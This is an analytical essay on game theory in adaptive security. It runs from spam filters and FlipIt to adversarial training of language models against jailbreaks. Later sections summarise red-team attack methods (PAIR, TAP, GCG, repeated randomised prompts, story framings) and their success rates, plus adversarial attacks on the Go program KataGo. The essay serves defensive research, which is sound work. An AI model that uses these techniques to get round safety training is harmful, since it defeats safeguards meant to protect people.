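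Legitimate mail that the filter blocks is even harder to count. People seldom search their junk folders for messages they aren't expecting, and messages that the provider refused to accept never reach those folders. A provider could therefore improve its reported block rate by making the filter stricter, and few users would discover what they had lost. Fraud statistics, by contrast, include successful attacks but leave out failed attempts and victims who never complain.

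The researchers who studied Storm could measure filters accurately because they knew how many messages the spammers had sent to the test accounts. This method works for bulk spam, since spammers will write to almost any address they can find. A criminal who picks victims individually has no reason to write to a test account.

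## Who has the last move when both sides keep updating?

The side that updates more slowly is generally the leader, because it has to plan for the other side's response. If a spam filter changes every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers are in effect the leader. A defender can sometimes gain by updating quickly, but if she only retrains against the latest attack, she may end up cycling through the same defenses. Training language models against an attacker that also learns has made them harder to jailbreak. In the game of Go, however, new attackers trained against a defended program beat it in most games.

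### A model answers last, but its developer moves first

Researchers describe the order of moves differently. In the security games of *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), the defender moves first. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) presents adversarial training as a game in which the adversary moves first by altering inputs, and the defender then updates the model. The attacker also moves first in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), where a language model receives the prompt before it answers.

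These descriptions cover different parts of the same sequence. Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday and an attacker sends it a prompt on Tuesday. The model answers last, but the developer had already fixed the rule that turns prompts into answers. An attacker with a copy of the model could work out the likely answer before sending anything, so he has the last free choice on Tuesday. If the developer uses his prompt to retrain the model on Wednesday, she is responding to him, as in Ge and Zhu's account.

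Wen and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the model gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts that no attacker would choose. They prove that the model in this equilibrium is always safe if every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal. This follows because they define an unsafe answer as one with a negative reward, so it can't be the best answer when a safe one is available.

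The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a model. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that corrects one answer may make another worse. The theorem also assumes that the prompt and the answer together determine whether the answer is safe. This assumption fails if a novelist and a poisoner ask the same question, because the same answer could be safe to give to the novelist but not to the poisoner.

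### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If a filter stays in place for months, a spammer does best to write messages that beat the current version. If the provider retrains it every few hours and the spammer adapts once a week, beating the current version helps him little, because his results for the week depend on how the filter changes in response to his messages. He therefore has to anticipate those changes when he writes the messages.

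The theorem behind this requires the faster side to be quick enough to finish adapting between two moves by the slower side. The slower side must also learn from experience to anticipate the response. By this standard, the developer of a language model usually leads, because an attacker can rewrite a prompt in seconds, much faster than the developer can retrain the model.

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading. Zrnic and colleagues show that in some other games, both sides do better if the attacker leads. In one of their examples, a decision-maker predicts people's results from a feature x, which they can raise to get a better prediction. Suppose x averages 0 before anyone changes it, with a standard deviation of 1, and the true result equals the original x plus some noise. The decision-maker multiplies x by a weight θ. If everyone raises x by m, the most accurate weight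 is

θ = 1 / (1 + m²),

and each person's prediction rises by mθ. People can raise x by at most 2.

| Who leads | Amount people add to x | Weight θ | Rise in each prediction | Decision-maker's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| The people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People add as much to x as they can when the decision-maker moves first, because the weight on x is already set. They add less when they move first, because adding more would make the decision-maker rely less on x.

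This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the decision-maker can only multiply x by a weight. If she could also subtract a constant, she could cancel any change that everyone makes. The second is that people act as a group. One person's change barely affects the weight, so each would prefer to add 2 while everyone else adds 1. Competing spammers would have the same problem.

The second example in the paper is closer to spam filtering. Only people who belong in the rejected class change their features, so the decision-maker can't cancel the change by subtracting a constant from everyone. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do at least as well when these people lead as when the decision-maker leads. In simulations, both did strictly better when the possible changes were large and at least half the population belonged in the rejected class. When the possible changes were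 small, the order made no difference.

### Moves that the other side can't see

A defender may not know she needs to update. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which two players compete for control of a resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any time, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither learns who was in control until making a move.

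Suppose control is worth 1 a day, resetting the system costs the defender 1, and breaking in costs the attacker 2. Each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting time. If the defender resets every four days, an attacker who breaks in less often than that keeps control for an average of two days after each break-in, which is worth exactly what the break-in cost. In equilibrium, the attacker breaks in every eight days and makes no profit. The defender has control three quarters of the time and gains 0.5 a day after the cost of resets.

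The defender could do better by committing to reset slightly more often than once every four days. The attacker would then lose money on every break-in and give up, and she would gain almost 0.75 a day. As with the committed spam filter, she would still have to pay for the defence after the attacks stopped.

This works only if the attacker doesn't know when the resets happen. If he can look up the last reset each time he breaks in, and the schedule is regular, he can predict the next one. He can then strike just after every reset and control the system almost all the time. The defender could randomize the timing so that knowing the last reset doesn't help him predict the next. But to make break-ins unprofitable, she would have to reset every two days on average, and her gain would fall to 0.5 a day.

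Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and checking cloud services. It fits filters less well, because retraining a filter may leave a secret jailbreak working, whereas a new password locks out everyone who stole the old one.

### Misleading a defender who learns

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs could try several strategies and infer the attacker's preferences from his responses. Gan and colleagues show how the attacker can exploit this by responding as if he had different preferences.

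In their example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target, while the attacker gains 3 for a success at A and 1 for a success at B. If the defender knows these payoffs, her best commitment is to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects the same gain from either target, and under the usual assumption that he breaks ties in the defender's favor, he attacks A. On average, he gains 0.75 and she loses 0.25.

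If the attacker behaves throughout as if both targets were worth 1 to him, the defender concludes that she should guard each half the time. He then attacks A, gaining 1.5 while she loses 0.5. Because the attack looks consistent with his pretended preferences, she can't tell him apart from an attacker who really values both targets equally.

The paper proves that, in this type of game, the attacker always has a best lie that leads the defender to her maximin strategy, the one that minimises her worst possible loss. She could have found this strategy without knowing anything about him, so she gains nothing by learning, but the lie can't leave her with less than that strategy guarantees.

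She can regain the lead by committing to a policy, a rule for how she will use what she learns. For instance, she could announce that she will guard B only 49% of the time whenever the evidence points to equal protection. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretense. He gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best policy, and a rougher one for a defender who doesn't know which payoffs are possible.

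The model leaves out the attacker's losses while the defender is still learning, and it assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception indefinitely. Both assumptions fit a single patient attacker better than a crowd of spammers, each of whom would rather let someone else bear the losses from deceiving the defender.

### Retraining in circles

Even without deception, a defender who always responds to the latest attack may never reach an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, the attacker can change it by up to 0.02, and the defender retrains fully after each attack.

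| Round | Attacker's change to class +1 | New average in class +1 | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0 | 0.01 | Positive |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The attacker makes the opposite change to class −1. Each new classifier handles the previous attack but fails against the next. The game still has an equilibrium. If the attacker changes the feature by only 0.01, its average becomes zero in both classes and the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker then has no reason to change the attack, because altering a feature the classifier ignores has no effect.

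Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that matched the class 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones like the one in the table. The classifier that retrained against each attack in turn was always a round behind, and was 100% accurate without an attack but 0% accurate under attack. They trained another classifier to act like a Stackelberg leader by minimising its loss against the attack that its own weights would provoke. It was 70% accurate with or without an attack, because it relied almost entirely on the strong feature.

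Adversarial training can still work despite this result, because in practice programs change the parameters only slightly before computing a new attack, which is close to minimising the worst-case loss directly. When Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the alternating method did about as well as direct minimisation if it took one small step per attack, but got worse as it took more steps before the next attack.

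### Training language models against each other

Several groups now train an attacking and a defending language model together. In MAGIC, the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and the defender is trained to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Wen and colleagues first taught the attacker 20 known techniques, then trained the two models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned. On a standard test of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The same program scored answers during training and in this test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that program's scoring.

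*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender models at the same time. The game is non-zero-sum because in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker gains if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. On fixed prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 31.6% to 4.7% after training.

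Both groups also tested their models against attacks that were not used in training. In PAIR and TAP, a language model revises its prompts based on the target's replies. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters, often meaningless, that makes the target comply. These are the attacks' success rates against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack | Before MAGIC | After MAGIC | Before AdvGame | After AdvGame |
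|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44% | 25% | 45% | 7% |
| TAP | 64% | 36% | 49% | 10% |
| GCG | 44% | 11% | 62% | 25% |

The table shows that some of the robustness extends to attackers not used in training, but it can't be used to rank the methods because the groups set up their tests differently. AdvGame performed worst against GCG, which uses unreadable strings that were deliberately excluded from AdvGame's training. MAGIC helped little in longer conversations. The attack success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4% when an attack counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked.

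The evidence that the attacker has to keep learning is mixed. When AdvGame's attacker learned only to write in the right format, attacks' success rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on one set of prompts but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Having the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each separately mattered more, as did generating training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker after its initial training reduced the success rate on one test from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender then answered only 81% of harmless requests on another test, compared with 94.5% after full training. Training the attacker further seems to have made MAGIC's defender more useful rather than safer.

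An attacker that learns may also settle on a few tricks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender in three runs, with two attacker updates for each defender update. After 24 attacker updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request was 61% to 63% of its original level. Stories and hypothetical situations made up 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% by the end.

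The attacks became more effective as they became more alike. Against the original defender, the share of requests for which the first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Against the defender it was training with, the attacker's success rate also rose, from about 4% in the earliest updates to 40% in the last ones. In MAGIC, by contrast, progress became increasingly hard for the attacker. The number of updates each side gets could explain this difference, but so could the models or the rewards.

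Tava had no comparison with a fixed defender, so the narrowing may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training the two models together. Longer attacks also explain part of the narrowing, but among attacks of similar length, diversity still fell to about 70% of its original level. Tava stopped training after promising interim results and did not run the planned tests on new requests.

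### New attackers in Go

A stricter test is to finish training the defender and then train a new attacker against it. Researchers have done this in Go, which suits the defender in some ways. It is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and the attacker can make only legal moves. Under the usual scoring, which rules out draws, one of the two colours can force a win with perfect play. A perfect program that played each colour equally often would therefore win at least half its games, even against an opponent who knew exactly how it worked.

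In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 15% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat a top program without a computer's help.

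KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training a new adversary against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of these defences worked against the old attacks, but none withstood a new one. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defenders had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general danger.

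The programs lose these games because they are still far from perfect play, even though no human can beat them in an ordinary game. Go itself gives no built-in advantage to the side that adapts second, since an opponent could study a perfect player indefinitely without gaining an edge. Such a weakness matters most when the attacker can train against a fixed copy of the system, because the defender can't respond until the attacker has finished.

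### More computing power for both sides

In work first published in 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues measured what attackers and defenders each gain from more computing power by attacking language models of many sizes on tasks such as recognising spam. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computation overall. Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

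Howe and colleagues found that, for every model they studied, attackers gained more from a proportional increase in computing than defenders gained from the same increase in adversarial training. For example, if a defender uses ten times as much computing for training and an attacker needs only five times as much to restore the previous success rate, the balance shifts towards the attacker. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

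Attackers can also use computing power to try many versions of the same request. John Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could jailbreak GPT-4o on 89% of harmful requests by trying each one up to 10,000 times with random changes to details such as capitalization and spelling. The success rate rose with the number of attempts regularly enough that they could predict it from smaller trials. A provider could prevent much of this by limiting attempts.

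A defender can use more computation after the attack arrives. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving reasoning models more time to work on an answer often reduced attack success towards zero, without any adversarial training. The developer still fixes the rule in advance, but the model can examine the particular prompt. Extra time helped less when the rules were unclear about whether a request was allowed, because the attacker could exploit that ambiguity.

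The outcome also depends on how capable the attacking model is relative to its target. Alexander Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models in 2025. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a developer keeps the same model in service while attackers get access to better ones, that model will therefore probably become easier to break.
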